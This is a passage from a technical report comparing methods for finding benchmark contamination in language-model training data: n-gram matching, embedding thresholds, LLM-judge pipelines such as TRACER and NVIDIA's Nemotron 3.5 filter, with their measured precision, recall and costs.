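A perfect detector scores 1, one that finds no reworded questions scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5 on these pairs. The table gives the scores for English paraphrases and Chinese translations.

| Method | Algebra, English | Algebra, Chinese | Sociology, English | Sociology, Chinese | US history, English | US history, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
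| Shared 10-gram | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English embeddings | 0.985 | 0.179 | 0.985 | 0.020 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.934 | 0.939 | 0.985 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Embedding search and LLM judge | 0.960 | 0.990 | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

The zeros for 10-gram matching are expected, since the researchers had kept only paraphrases that an overlap check missed. Embeddings did much better, but their results varied by subject, language and model.

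The F1 scores can be converted into approximate counts because the tests included exact copies. An embedding model always catches these, since identical texts have a similarity of 1, so any shortfall in the exact-copy score must come from random pairs flagged by mistake. By this estimate, the English model found 98 or 99 of the 100 English paraphrases in algebra and sociology, but only about 70 in US history. It found 10, 1 and 0 of the Chinese translations in the three subjects, respectively.

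The multilingual model found at least 97 of 100 in every group except the English paraphrases of US history questions, where it found only 6, even though it recognized 99 Chinese translations of questions from the same subject. Yang and colleagues note that the model performs poorly on US history but do not explain why. The multilingual model also made the most false alarms, flagging 13 of the 100 random algebra pairs.

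For HumanEval, the researchers compared the original Python problems with rewritten Python versions and with translations into C and JavaScript. They used a similarity threshold of 0.9 for embeddings from CodeLlama, a programming model, and 0.6 for those from the English text model.

| Method | Python | C | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-gram | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeLlama embeddings | 0.903 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
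| English text embeddings | 0.938 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Embedding search and LLM judge | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.980 |

The text model did better than the programming model on all three. Both had more trouble with programs in another language, as the English model did with Chinese.

These tests make embedding search look more precise than it would be in practice, because half of the pairs were contaminated. Contamination is rare in a real corpus, so a filter that wrongly flagged even 1% of the clean documents would flag mostly clean text. The English model flagged between 1% and 4% of the random pairs. The rate per comparison would be lower for most web pages, which resemble an algebra question less than another algebra question does. But the filter compares every page with thousands of test items, so each clean page has many chances to be wrongly flagged.

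### Algebra, sociology and history need different thresholds

Yang and colleagues measured the similarity between questions within each subject to see why one threshold did not suit every subject. Algebra questions tended to be closer together than sociology questions. Many algebra questions use the same few terms and the same format, like the two group theory questions with identical answer options.

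At a similarity threshold of 0.4, the filter counts many pairs of different algebra questions as duplicates. Raising the threshold to 0.8 separates algebra paraphrases from other algebra questions, but the filter then misses many sociology paraphrases, which are less similar to their originals. In US history, the researchers found it hard to distinguish a paraphrase from other questions in the subject.

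Setting a separate threshold for each subject, based on how similar its different questions are to each other, corrects for subjects whose questions all look alike. It does not help when a clean training problem is closer to a test question than a paraphrase of that question is, which can easily happen with problems that differ only in their numbers. In that case, any threshold that removes the paraphrase also removes the clean problem.

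### Eight removal rules for mathematics data

Xin's *What Should We Remove?* (October 2026) measures how often embedding-similarity filters are right on real training data. It uses sixteen mathematics datasets containing 1,673,514 problems, about 1.2 million of them distinct, and six benchmarks containing 1,949 test questions.

Comparing every problem with every test question gives about 3.3 billion pairs, which an existing search pipeline reduced to 21,796 candidates. It kept a pair if the texts were nearly identical, shared enough n-grams, or had an embedding similarity of at least 0.80. The embedding model was Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which NVIDIA also used for Nemotron.

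Xin then compared eight rules for deciding which problems to remove:

- The exact rule removes only identical or nearly identical problems.
- The lexical rule also removes problems that contain at least half of a test question's 13-grams, or whose estimated Jaccard similarity to it is at least 0.7.
- Five embedding rules remove everything the lexical rule does, plus any problem whose cosine similarity to a test question reaches 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 or 0.98.
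- The judge rule removes exact matches and relies on an LLM judge's verdict for most other candidates it removes. It uses fixed limits for candidates the judge has not read.

To find out which removals were correct, two reviewers labelled 594 candidate pairs without seeing the similarity scores, the rules' decisions, the name of the dataset or each other's labels. A pair counted as contaminated if the training problem was the same as the test question or gave away its solution. It counted as clean if the two problems shared a template but had different numbers and different answers, were only related, or were unrelated. The reviewers could also mark a pair as uncertain. They agreed on 89.4% of the pairs, and a third review settled the other 63.

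Xin used 448 of these pairs to look for a suitable threshold. The other 146 came from three datasets and a set of benchmark questions not used for calibration. The table shows precision and recall on these held-out pairs, weighted to represent all the candidates, and the share of the full data that each rule removes. The last column comes from a separate check of 80 training problems.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | Share of data removed | Wrong removals in the check |
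|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 7% | 0.005% | no removals |
| Lexical | 70% | 30% | 0.061% | 1 of 4 |
| Cosine 0.98 or more | 70% | 30% | 0.066% | 1 of 4 |
| Cosine 0.95 or more | 82% | 63% | 0.089% | 1 of 5 |
| Cosine 0.90 or more | 67% | 88% | 0.163% | 3 of 7 |
| Cosine 0.85 or more | 28% | 97% | 0.460% | 19 of 25 |
| Cosine 0.80 or more | 16% | 99% | 0.960% | 52 of 59 |
| LLM judge | 98% | 98% | 0.079% | 0 of 6 |

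None of the five embedding rules reached 90% on both precision and recall. The rule with a 0.80 threshold caught almost every contaminated candidate, but about five in six of the pairs it flagged were clean. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 added roughly 9 contaminated pairs and 1,165 clean ones, according to the weighted figures. Xin attributes many of the errors to the practice of writing mathematics problems by reusing a scenario with new numbers or a different order of conditions.

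Before seeing any labels, Xin decided to pick the lowest threshold with at least 90% precision on the calibration pairs, counting uncertain pairs as errors. No threshold met this target, and the best one, 0.90, had a precision of 21%. By the same measure, the judge rule also missed the target on the calibration pairs, with 81% precision, but it reached 94% on the held-out pairs.

The same threshold also gave very different results on the two groups of data. At 0.95, precision was 82% on the held-out pairs and 21% on the calibration pairs. Part of the difference comes from the lexical rule, which every embedding rule includes and whose own precision was 70% on the held-out pairs and 18% on the calibration pairs. But the difference remains among the pairs that only the embedding adds. On the held-out data, a cosine of at least 0.95 added about 139 contaminated pairs and 5 clean ones, so 97%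 of the additions were correct. On the calibration data, it added about 31 contaminated pairs and 63 clean ones, so only a third were correct. A developer who chose 0.95 because it worked well on one group would have been badly misled about the other.

A training problem may resemble more than one test question, so one harmless match does not prove that removing the problem was a mistake. Xin therefore took five problems from each dataset, 80 in total, and had the reviewers examine all 83 of their candidate matches. A removal counted as wrong only if every match was clean. The 0.80 rule removed 59 of the 80 problems. Of those removals, 52 were wrong and 2 remained uncertain.

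With so few problems from each dataset, 52 of 59 is not a reliable estimate for all 16,067 removals. The judge rule had no confirmed mistakes, but this result is based on six removals, one of which was uncertain. The study also covers only English mathematics, and the same two people labelled all the pairs.

More seriously, the recall figures count only contaminated pairs that were already candidates. A pair with little shared wording became a candidate only if its cosine similarity was at least 0.80, so the 0.80 rule was bound to find nearly all the contaminated candidates. A paraphrase with a similarity of 0.75 and few words in common with the test question was never a candidate, so missing it did not lower any rule's recall. True recall could be much lower than 99% for the 0.80 rule and 98% for the judge rule.

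Wrong removals may still be acceptable, since even the 0.80 rule removes less than 1% of the data. Chang and colleagues accepted them for Rufus-Air. Their searches confirmed contamination in 58 of nine million training examples, but they removed 658, including all the borderline cases, which was less than 0.01% of the data.

Similar problems may be particularly useful practice, which is a reason to keep them. Xin did not train models on the filtered datasets, so the study cannot show whether removing these problems affects performance. Spiesberger and colleagues saw no clear benefit when they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on texts that were similar to benchmark items but not duplicates. Scores barely changed on MuSR and MBPP and fell on ZebraLogic. But those texts were often less similar to the test items than a mathematics problem with changed numbers is to the original.

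### Different results at the same similarity

In NVIDIA's test for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, a similar threshold flagged none of the 12,763 clean questions, which came from other benchmarks in the same fields. For the contaminated examples, NVIDIA altered every question in two benchmarks in thirteen ways, including typing errors, cropping, paraphrase, translation and generalization of the problem, each at four strengths.

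At a threshold of 0.85, embedding similarity flagged none of the clean questions. It found 61.2% of the altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 26.3% for n-gram overlap. On GPQA Diamond, it found about half. It missed most translations, which had to be caught with an LLM judge, so current embeddings still have some of the weakness that Yang and colleagues saw in 2023. The recall figures somewhat understate how well the method works, because some heavily cropped or generalized versions no longer identify the original question.

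Xin's 0.85 rule used the same embedding model, yet only 28% of the held-out pairs it flagged were contaminated. NVIDIA compared short windows of text, while Xin's pipeline embedded up to 256 tokens of each problem, but the difference in clean examples probably matters more. NVIDIA took its clean examples from separate benchmarks, which seldom contain slight variations of each other's questions, while Xin's came from mathematics datasets full of reused templates and were already among the closest matches in 3.3 billion pairs. A test on unrelated questions is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a threshold will cause in training data that resembles the benchmark.

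Spiesberger and colleagues had a more favourable result on real training data. For MBPP and CodeForces, they plotted the share of semantic duplicates against cosine similarity, using 128,408 pairs from Olmo 3's data. The share was below 1% for similarities under about 0.35, rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60–85% above 0.8. They suggest 0.5 to 0.6 as a practical threshold, but in Xin's data even a threshold of 0.80 was far too low for reliable removal.

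The two studies' results differ partly because they used different embedding models. Spiesberger and colleagues used one with 8 billion parameters and Xin used one with 0.6 billion, so a similarity of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in both. The studies also cover different topics. Mathematics datasets contain many problems written from a shared template, which produces high similarity between problems with different answers. The rate for Olmo 3 is also uncertain above a similarity of 0.8, because few pairs scored that high.

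Differing definitions of a duplicate probably explain a large part of the gap. Spiesberger and colleagues count many problems as duplicates that Xin's reviewers would have labelled clean. Only 27% of their CodeForces duplicates and 30% of their MBPP duplicates restated the same problem. If those proportions held at every level of similarity, counting only restatements would reduce the duplicate rate above 0.8 from 60–85% to 16–26%, close to the 16% precision of Xin's 0.80 rule. The true figure should be higher, because restatements are probably more common among the most similar pairs, but the difference in definition alone could still account for much of the disagreement.

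## Language-model judges and combined pipelines

An embedding search cannot reliably tell whether two mathematics problems are the same problem or two problems built from one template. A language model can, but having it read every pair of training text and test question would take far too much computation. Recent pipelines therefore work in two stages. A fast search finds the training texts that most resemble each benchmark item. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare two texts, then decides which of those texts pose the same problem as the item.

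### The LLM decontaminator

Yang and colleagues published an early pipeline of this kind in 2023 and called it the LLM decontaminator. For each benchmark item, it does the following:

1. It compares the item's embedding with those of all the training texts and keeps the k most similar texts.
2. It puts the item and each of these texts into a fixed prompt, and GPT-4 answers "True" if the text may be a reworded version of the item and "False" if not.
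3. It records every pair that gets a "True".

If the search returns k candidates for each of N benchmark items, the judge reads k × N pairs, however large the training set is. With k = 1, 164 calls to GPT-4 are enough to check HumanEval against 1.6 million documents. But the search finds at most k duplicates of each item, so a developer who sets k to 1 and deletes what the judge flags will leave any further copies in place. Setting k to 1 is therefore good for measuring how much of a benchmark has leaked, but not for cleaning a corpus.

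The judge flagged none of the random pairs in the researchers' own test, so its F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.995 mean that it found between 89 and 99 of the 100 rewritten items in each group, including Chinese translations and programs in other languages. The random pairs were easy to reject, however, because two questions drawn at random seldom share a template.

### TRACER's four labels

Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *TRACER*, describe a pipeline for programming tasks that replaces the yes-or-no verdict with four labels.

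The pipeline begins with normalization, in which a language model rewrites every task description in the same concise style. For example, one HumanEval task is to check whether every opening bracket in a string has a matching closing one, and it is written as a Python function header with a comment and four examples. A training task describes the same problem in a long paragraph about "a valid parentheses sequence". Normalization turns each description into a single sentence, and the two sentences are much alike. The researchers checked 480 rewritten descriptions by hand, and 471 had kept their meaning. Most of the other nine had lost a constraint or an edge case.

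The pipeline then embeds the normalized descriptions and labels a pair as identical if the similarity is at least 0.9 and as unrelated if it is 0.6 or less. The judge reads only the pairs in between and assigns each pair one of the four labels.

| Label | Benchmark task | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical | Return the largest number in a list | Find the largest number in an array |
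| Nearly identical | Return the largest number in a list | Return the largest number and its position |
| Shared logic | Return the longest string, breaking ties alphabetically | Print the longest string |
| Unrelated | Reverse a string | Find the shortest path through a weighted network |

The boundary between the middle two labels is vague. The two tasks about the longest string differ only in how they handle ties, so calling them nearly identical would be just as reasonable.

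Finally, a filter removes pairs in which either task is trivial. A language model labels a task as trivial if it is a single operation that a built-in function already performs and that programmers use as a small step in larger programs. The filter removed 18.6% of the pairs that the judge had labelled as contaminated. It should also remove the first pair in the table, because Python's built-in max function performs the whole task.

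The filter exists because such tasks are so common in tutorials that finding one in both a benchmark and a training set doesn't indicate a leak. It makes sense for investigating where leaks come from, but someone who wants to know whether a score is inflated may still need those pairs, because the model has been trained on the benchmark's task whether or not there was a leak.

### Test results for TRACER

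To test the pipeline, Di and colleagues paired tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems, with tasks from three fine-tuning datasets. They kept the 171,654 pairs with an embedding similarity above 0.5 and labelled random samples of these by hand. The final test has 540 pairs, of which 29 are functionally identical, 108 are nearly identical, 128 share logic and 275 are unrelated. Because these pairs are candidates from real datasets, they are harder to tell apart than random pairs.

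To compare with older methods, the researchers counted the first three labels as contaminated. The last row of the table is a baseline calculated for this report from the label counts.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER with GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Program similarity | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Embedding threshold alone | not given | not given | 0.58 |
| Word search | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
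| LLM decontaminator with GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Flagging every pair | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

About half of the pairs are contaminated, so a program that flagged all of them would score 0.66. Neither the older methods nor a similarity threshold beats that. TRACER does much better, but its recall, like the recall figures in Xin's study, was measured only on duplicates with a similarity above 0.5.

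The LLM decontaminator had near-perfect scores in 2023 with GPT-4, but its recall here was 0.17 with GPT-5. The main difference between the two tests is what counts as contamination. In 2023, every contaminated pair consisted of a test item and a rewritten version of it. Here, 128 of the 265 contaminated pairs are different problems that share an algorithm. A judge that looks for reworded problems should reject those pairs, so even a perfect one would reach a recall of only 137/265, or 0.52.

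Shared logic explains only part of the shortfall. A recall of 0.17 means that the decontaminator flagged about 45 pairs, so it must have missed at least 92 of the 137 pairs that people labelled identical or nearly identical. Many of those were probably variants with an added requirement, such as returning the position of the largest number as well as its value. Solving such a training task would also solve the benchmark task, but neither task is a rewording of the other. Everything the decontaminator flagged was contaminated (a precision of 1.00), which fits this explanation.

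The judge's quality matters more when it has to choose among all four labels. GPT-5 had an average F1 score of 0.91 across the labels, compared with 0.81 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.78 for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 0.72 for the much smaller Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B recognized identical tasks as well as GPT-5, with an F1 of 0.96, but scored only 0.60 on nearly identical tasks and 0.57 on shared logic.

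The researchers examined 59 of GPT-5's errors. In 30 of them, the model missed the idea common to both tasks or gave too much weight to surface details. For example, it labelled two prime-factorization tasks "nearly identical" because one asked for a PHP function, while the human label was "functionally identical". In another 22, it confused neighbouring labels. Some of these cases are difficult even for people. For example, GPT-5 labelled a task that keeps only the integers in a list as sharing logic with one that removes the odd numbers, but the human annotators disagreed.

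### What each stage contributes

Di and colleagues also removed one stage at a time and measured the F1 score on the four labels.

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 0.91 |
| No embedding search before the judge | 0.89 |
| No filter for trivial tasks | 0.74 |
| No normalization | 0.72 |
| Similarity thresholds instead of a judge | 0.37 |

Replacing the judge reduces performance the most. Skipping normalization also causes a surprisingly large drop, given that normalization only changes style. Part of that drop may come from the thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9, which the researchers chose using normalized text.

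The embedding search hardly affects accuracy but cuts the cost of judging by 92%. GPT-5 judged 13,489 pairs for $128.60 with the search and all 171,654 pairs for $1,635.90 without it, at just under one cent per pair in both cases. Even the full set contains only pairs that an embedding search had already selected. HumanEval and the 20,000 tasks in CodeAlpaca alone form 3.3 million pairs, which would cost about $31,000 to judge at the same price.

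These figures seem to leave out normalization, because they rise in exact proportion to the number of pairs, while the number of descriptions to rewrite stays the same. Two of the three training sets together contain about 95,000 tasks. If rewriting each description takes around 400 tokens, including the instructions and examples in the prompt, those two sets would need 38 million tokens, about three times as many as the judge used. A developer could use a cheaper model for this step.

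*Physics-R1* (2026), which introduces a collection of olympiad physics problems, gives further evidence that the judge matters most at middling similarities. Its pipeline compares shared 5-grams, then embeddings, and then has Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the remaining pairs. The search found 4,846 pairs with a similarity of at least 0.85 between its test problems and SciInstruct, a science training set. The judge called every pair at 0.95 or above a close duplicate, but only 1.5% of those between 0.85 and 0.87.

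In one group of Xin's mathematics datasets, only a third of the pairs that an embedding threshold of 0.95 added were contaminated, so skipping the judge above that threshold would have wrongly flagged the rest. Part of the disagreement is again about definitions, because *Physics-R1* counts a problem with changed numbers as a close duplicate and Xin does not.

### NVIDIA's pipeline for Nemotron 3.5

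*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes a large-scale pipeline that NVIDIA used to check all the post-training data for these models against 30 benchmarks.

The program first reduces each training example to its problem statement, which is the user's message or the reinforcement-learning prompt, and removes boilerplate that recurs across the dataset. For each pair of training example and benchmark question, it then computes the share of the question's 8-grams and 13-grams that appear in the example, and the highest embedding similarity between their chunks. For each question, the program keeps the 20 examples with the highest combined score and the top two on each score separately. It passes a pair to the judge if the similarity is at least 0.75 or the n-gram overlap is at least 0.5.

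The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reads up to 8,000 characters of each text. It has to write one sentence of reasoning before it chooses one of six labels:

- direct copy
- paraphrase
- answer leakage, where solving the training problem also produces the benchmark's answer
- method leakage, where the same method solves both problems and only surface details or numbers differ
- style overlap, where only the topic, field or format is the same
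- no contamination

The judge also rates how unfair an advantage the training example would give, from 0 to 4. The program deletes an example if, for any benchmark question, the judge gives it one of the first four labels and a rating of 3 or 4.

The separate severity rating lets NVIDIA avoid a fixed rule for pairs like the age puzzles about Emil and Diane, which have the same structure but different numbers. The judge would probably label that pair method leakage and then rate how much it matters. Xin's pipeline instead labels judged pairs "same", "subsumes", "variant" or "different", and removes only those labeled "same" or "subsumes". NVIDIA's approach is more flexible but harder to reproduce, because the decision depends on how one particular model applies the term "unfair advantage".

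### Detection by type of alteration

In NVIDIA's test, the judge detected 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench 2.1 questions and 79.1% of the altered GPQA Diamond questions. It wrongly flagged one of the 12,763 clean questions. A different language model wrote the paraphrases and translations so that the judge would not be tested on its own wording.

The next table shows detection by type of alteration, averaged over four strengths. A version counts as found if the judge or either of the two scores matched it to its original question.

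| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, changed capitals, or hidden among other questions | 100% | 100% |
| Words reordered locally | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Extra spaces | 92.7% | 93.9% |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| Typing errors | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Only the middle kept | 82.6% | 63.1% |
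| Only the end kept | 80.9% | 71.1% |
| Problem made more general | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

The pipeline finds nearly all paraphrases. It does worst on texts with many missing words, but some of these are too incomplete to help a model. Its 65–74% detection rate for generalized problems is more worrying, because more general problems made up 23% of the MBPP duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues classified, and a model that can solve the general problem can usually solve the specific one. But NVIDIA's strongest generalizations are very vague, so the pipeline may do better on those in real data.

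GPQA questions are harder to recognize than Terminal-Bench tasks because they are short, and a fragment of one may fit many other questions. A fragment of a long Terminal-Bench task often still contains distinctive file names and commands.

### What NVIDIA removed

Of the 20,671 examples (0.09%) that the pipeline removed from the real training data, 14,793 were fine-tuning examples and 5,878 were reinforcement-learning problems.

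The overall match rate was 6.0%, but rates varied widely between benchmarks. The pipeline found matches for a quarter of MATH-500 and about 15% each of IFBench (instruction following) and KernelBench (GPU code). MMLU-Pro accounted for 1,254 of the 1,808 matched questions. Eight benchmarks, mostly recent tests of agents or expert knowledge, had no matches.

Several of the removed examples show why string matching was not enough. Some MATH-500 problems appeared in Chinese with a changed final question, such as asking for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator instead of the fraction. Training on these versions still teaches a model the original answer. For some questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, the training data contained a longer problem whose solution includes the benchmark's answer as an intermediate step. Terminal-Bench tasks appeared almost word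 for word in reinforcement-learning prompts, with different file paths and extra setup instructions.

NVIDIA had no correct labels for its real data, so nobody knows how many of these removals were right. The judge flagged about 3% of the pairs it checked. If it had wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless pairs, about a third of the flagged pairs would be mistakes. The single false alarm in NVIDIA's test suggests a much lower rate, but the closest matches in real training data are easier to mistake for contamination than the clean questions in that test.

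The pipeline also misses some contamination. It never sends the judge a duplicate that falls below both similarity thresholds or outside a question's top candidates. NVIDIA removed an average of 11 examples per matched question, so if the limit of 20 to 24 candidates applied to the training data as a whole, the most heavily duplicated questions may have had more copies than the judge received. The program compares only problem statements, so it also misses leaks of other material, such as grading rules.

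### How often judges are wrong

Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, against human labels before using it to estimate the number of duplicates in Olmo 3's data. For CodeForces, they took 23 pairs of each type and ran the judge ten times on each pair. For MBPP, they used 20 pairs of most types.

The judge recognized restated problems almost perfectly. It was less accurate on subsets, where the test problem is a special case or a component of the training problem. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces subsets and 16.5% of the MBPP subsets. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of any type of non-duplicate pair.

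These samples are small. The 30.4% is 7 of 23 pairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 51%. Repeating the judgment ten times shows whether the judge is consistent, but adds no new pairs.

False alarms add up when the judge checks hundreds of candidates for each test item. On unrelated MBPP pairs, 4.5% of the judge's verdicts were false alarms, a rate that would produce about 22 false duplicates among 500 unrelated texts. The true rate is very uncertain, because 4.5% is only 9 wrong verdicts out of 200, and nearly all of them could have come from a single confusing pair. The judge made no false alarms on unrelated CodeForces pairs, but there were only 23 pairs, so the true rate could still be several percent.

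The second check, by Gemini 3 Pro, should have removed many such errors, but it was not fully independent of the first. Its prompt included Flash's reasoning, with a warning that the reasoning might be wrong. Including a plausible argument for one verdict may make a model more likely to return the same verdict.

Xin's judge-based rule achieved 98% precision and recall on its held-out pairs, which shows that judges can do very well when the question is narrow. Whether two mathematics problems are the same, or one contains the other, is less open to interpretation than whether one gives away the "key insight" of the other. A judge applying the broader definition will probably make more errors, and the people who check it will probably disagree more.

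### Measures designed for program code

Software engineers have long had tools for finding copied code, which they call clones. They usually distinguish four types:

1. The code is identical except for layout and comments.
2. The programmer has also renamed variables or changed constants.
3. The programmer has also added, deleted or changed some statements.
4. The two programs do the same thing in different ways.

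Tools find the first three types by comparing the text, the sequence of tokens or the syntax tree, which represents how a program's parts fit together. The fourth type is much harder to find. HumanEval's one-line sum of the numbers from 1 to n and the CodeAlpaca loop that computes the same sum are clones of this type, but their syntax trees have little in common.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested a clone detector on MBPP that combined a search for clones with renamed variables, MinHash, and CodeBLEU, which compares programs' words, syntax and data flow. It found only 0.21% of the known duplicates. Many of these were in another programming language, solved a more general task, or used the same algorithm for a different purpose, and the detector was not built to find such duplicates.

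Program similarity did better in the TRACER test, with a recall of 0.57. This method, adapted from Riddell and colleagues, uses text similarity and the Dolos plagiarism score. Di and colleagues had tuned its threshold to 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1, using similar pairs. The original study required a perfect score, and the lower threshold explains both the higher recall and the precision of 0.76. Di and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to the variety of correct solutions to the same task.

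UniXcoder, an embedding model for code, found only 0.20% of the MBPP duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.8, although code embeddings should in principle recognize programs that do the same thing in different ways. The threshold may have been too high for this model. Two descriptions of the same programming task are often more alike than two solutions to it, so TRACER's pipeline compares only the descriptions. It would therefore miss code without a description, such as the C++ function for the volume of a sphere.

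### The cost of searching a whole pre-training corpus

Embedding the 260 GB of Olmo 3 data took about 384 GPU-hours, or two days on eight H100 GPUs. The table scales this up to full corpora, assuming four bytes of text per token and a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour.

| Text | Size | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The searched part of Olmo 3's data | 260 GB | 384 | about $1,000 |
| Olmo 3's main pre-training mix, 6 trillion tokens | 24 TB | 35,000 | about $90,000 |
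| Pre-training data of the largest K2-Horizon model, 15.1 trillion tokens | 60 TB | 89,000 | about $220,000 |
| A corpus of 30 trillion tokens, as for some Llama 4 models | 120 TB | 177,000 | about $440,000 |

Whether a developer can afford this depends on the size of the model it is training. Training takes about 6 × P operations per token for a model with P parameters, and computing an embedding takes about 2 × E for an embedding model with E parameters. The ratio is

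embedding cost / training cost = 2E / 6P = E / 3P

Embedding the whole corpus with the 8-billion-parameter embedding model from the Olmo 3 search would add about 38% to the compute needed to pre-train a 7-billion-parameter model like Olmo 3. For a model with 405 billion parameters, it would add less than 1%. NVIDIA's 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model would add only about 3% for Olmo 3, or 6% with NVIDIA's overlapping chunks. A small research group might reasonably decide against using the extra compute, but for a leading developer the embeddings would take little compute compared with the training run.

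Judging can cost much more than embedding if the aim is to delete every duplicate. In the search of Olmo 3's data, the most similar 0.1% is 350,000 texts per item, or 90 million pairs for MBPP's 257 tasks. At TRACER's price of just under one cent per pair, judging them all would cost about $860,000 for one small benchmark, and that search covered only a 1% sample of the pre-training data. Spiesberger and colleagues avoided this cost by judging at most a few hundred candidates per item, which is enough to show that duplicates exist but not to remove them all. A higher similarity threshold would lower the cost but miss more duplicates.

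Post-training data is much easier to clean than web pages. NVIDIA's figures imply about 23 million examples, each with a clearly marked problem statement that a program can compare with a test question. Web pages lack this marking, and a test question may appear anywhere in them. Leaks in post-training data are also more likely to affect the finished model, so a developer who can run a language-model judge on only some of the training data gains more by running it on this part.

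For pre-training data, developers still mostly rely on string matching, as the team behind *K2-Horizon* did in November 2026.

### A small open model for finding duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues propose that someone train and openly release a small model that scores whether two texts are semantic duplicates. Developers could filter with it instead of a similarity threshold, and pay far less than they would for a large commercial judge.

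They first fine-tuned two open models, each on about 13,000 pairs that their Gemini judge had labelled. The table shows how well the models reproduced the judge's labels on new pairs, a quarter of which were duplicates.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeForces | gpt-oss-20b | 97.3% | 83.6% |
| MBPP | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97.7% | 89.3% |

Precision would be lower in practice, because duplicates usually make up less than a quarter of candidate pairs. The CodeForces model wrongly flagged 3 of 384 clean pairs, or 0.8%. At that rate, its precision would fall to about 52% if only one candidate pair in a hundred were a duplicate. A developer could still use such a model between the embedding search and a stronger judge, to discard most of the clean pairs and pass on the rest.

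The recall figures also overstate the share of duplicates the models catch, since they count only duplicates that Gemini recognized. A model trained on Gemini's labels will tend to miss the same special cases that Gemini misses. Each model was trained for a single programming benchmark, so a filter for general use would need labels from mathematics, science and other subjects, preferably with people checking the hard cases.
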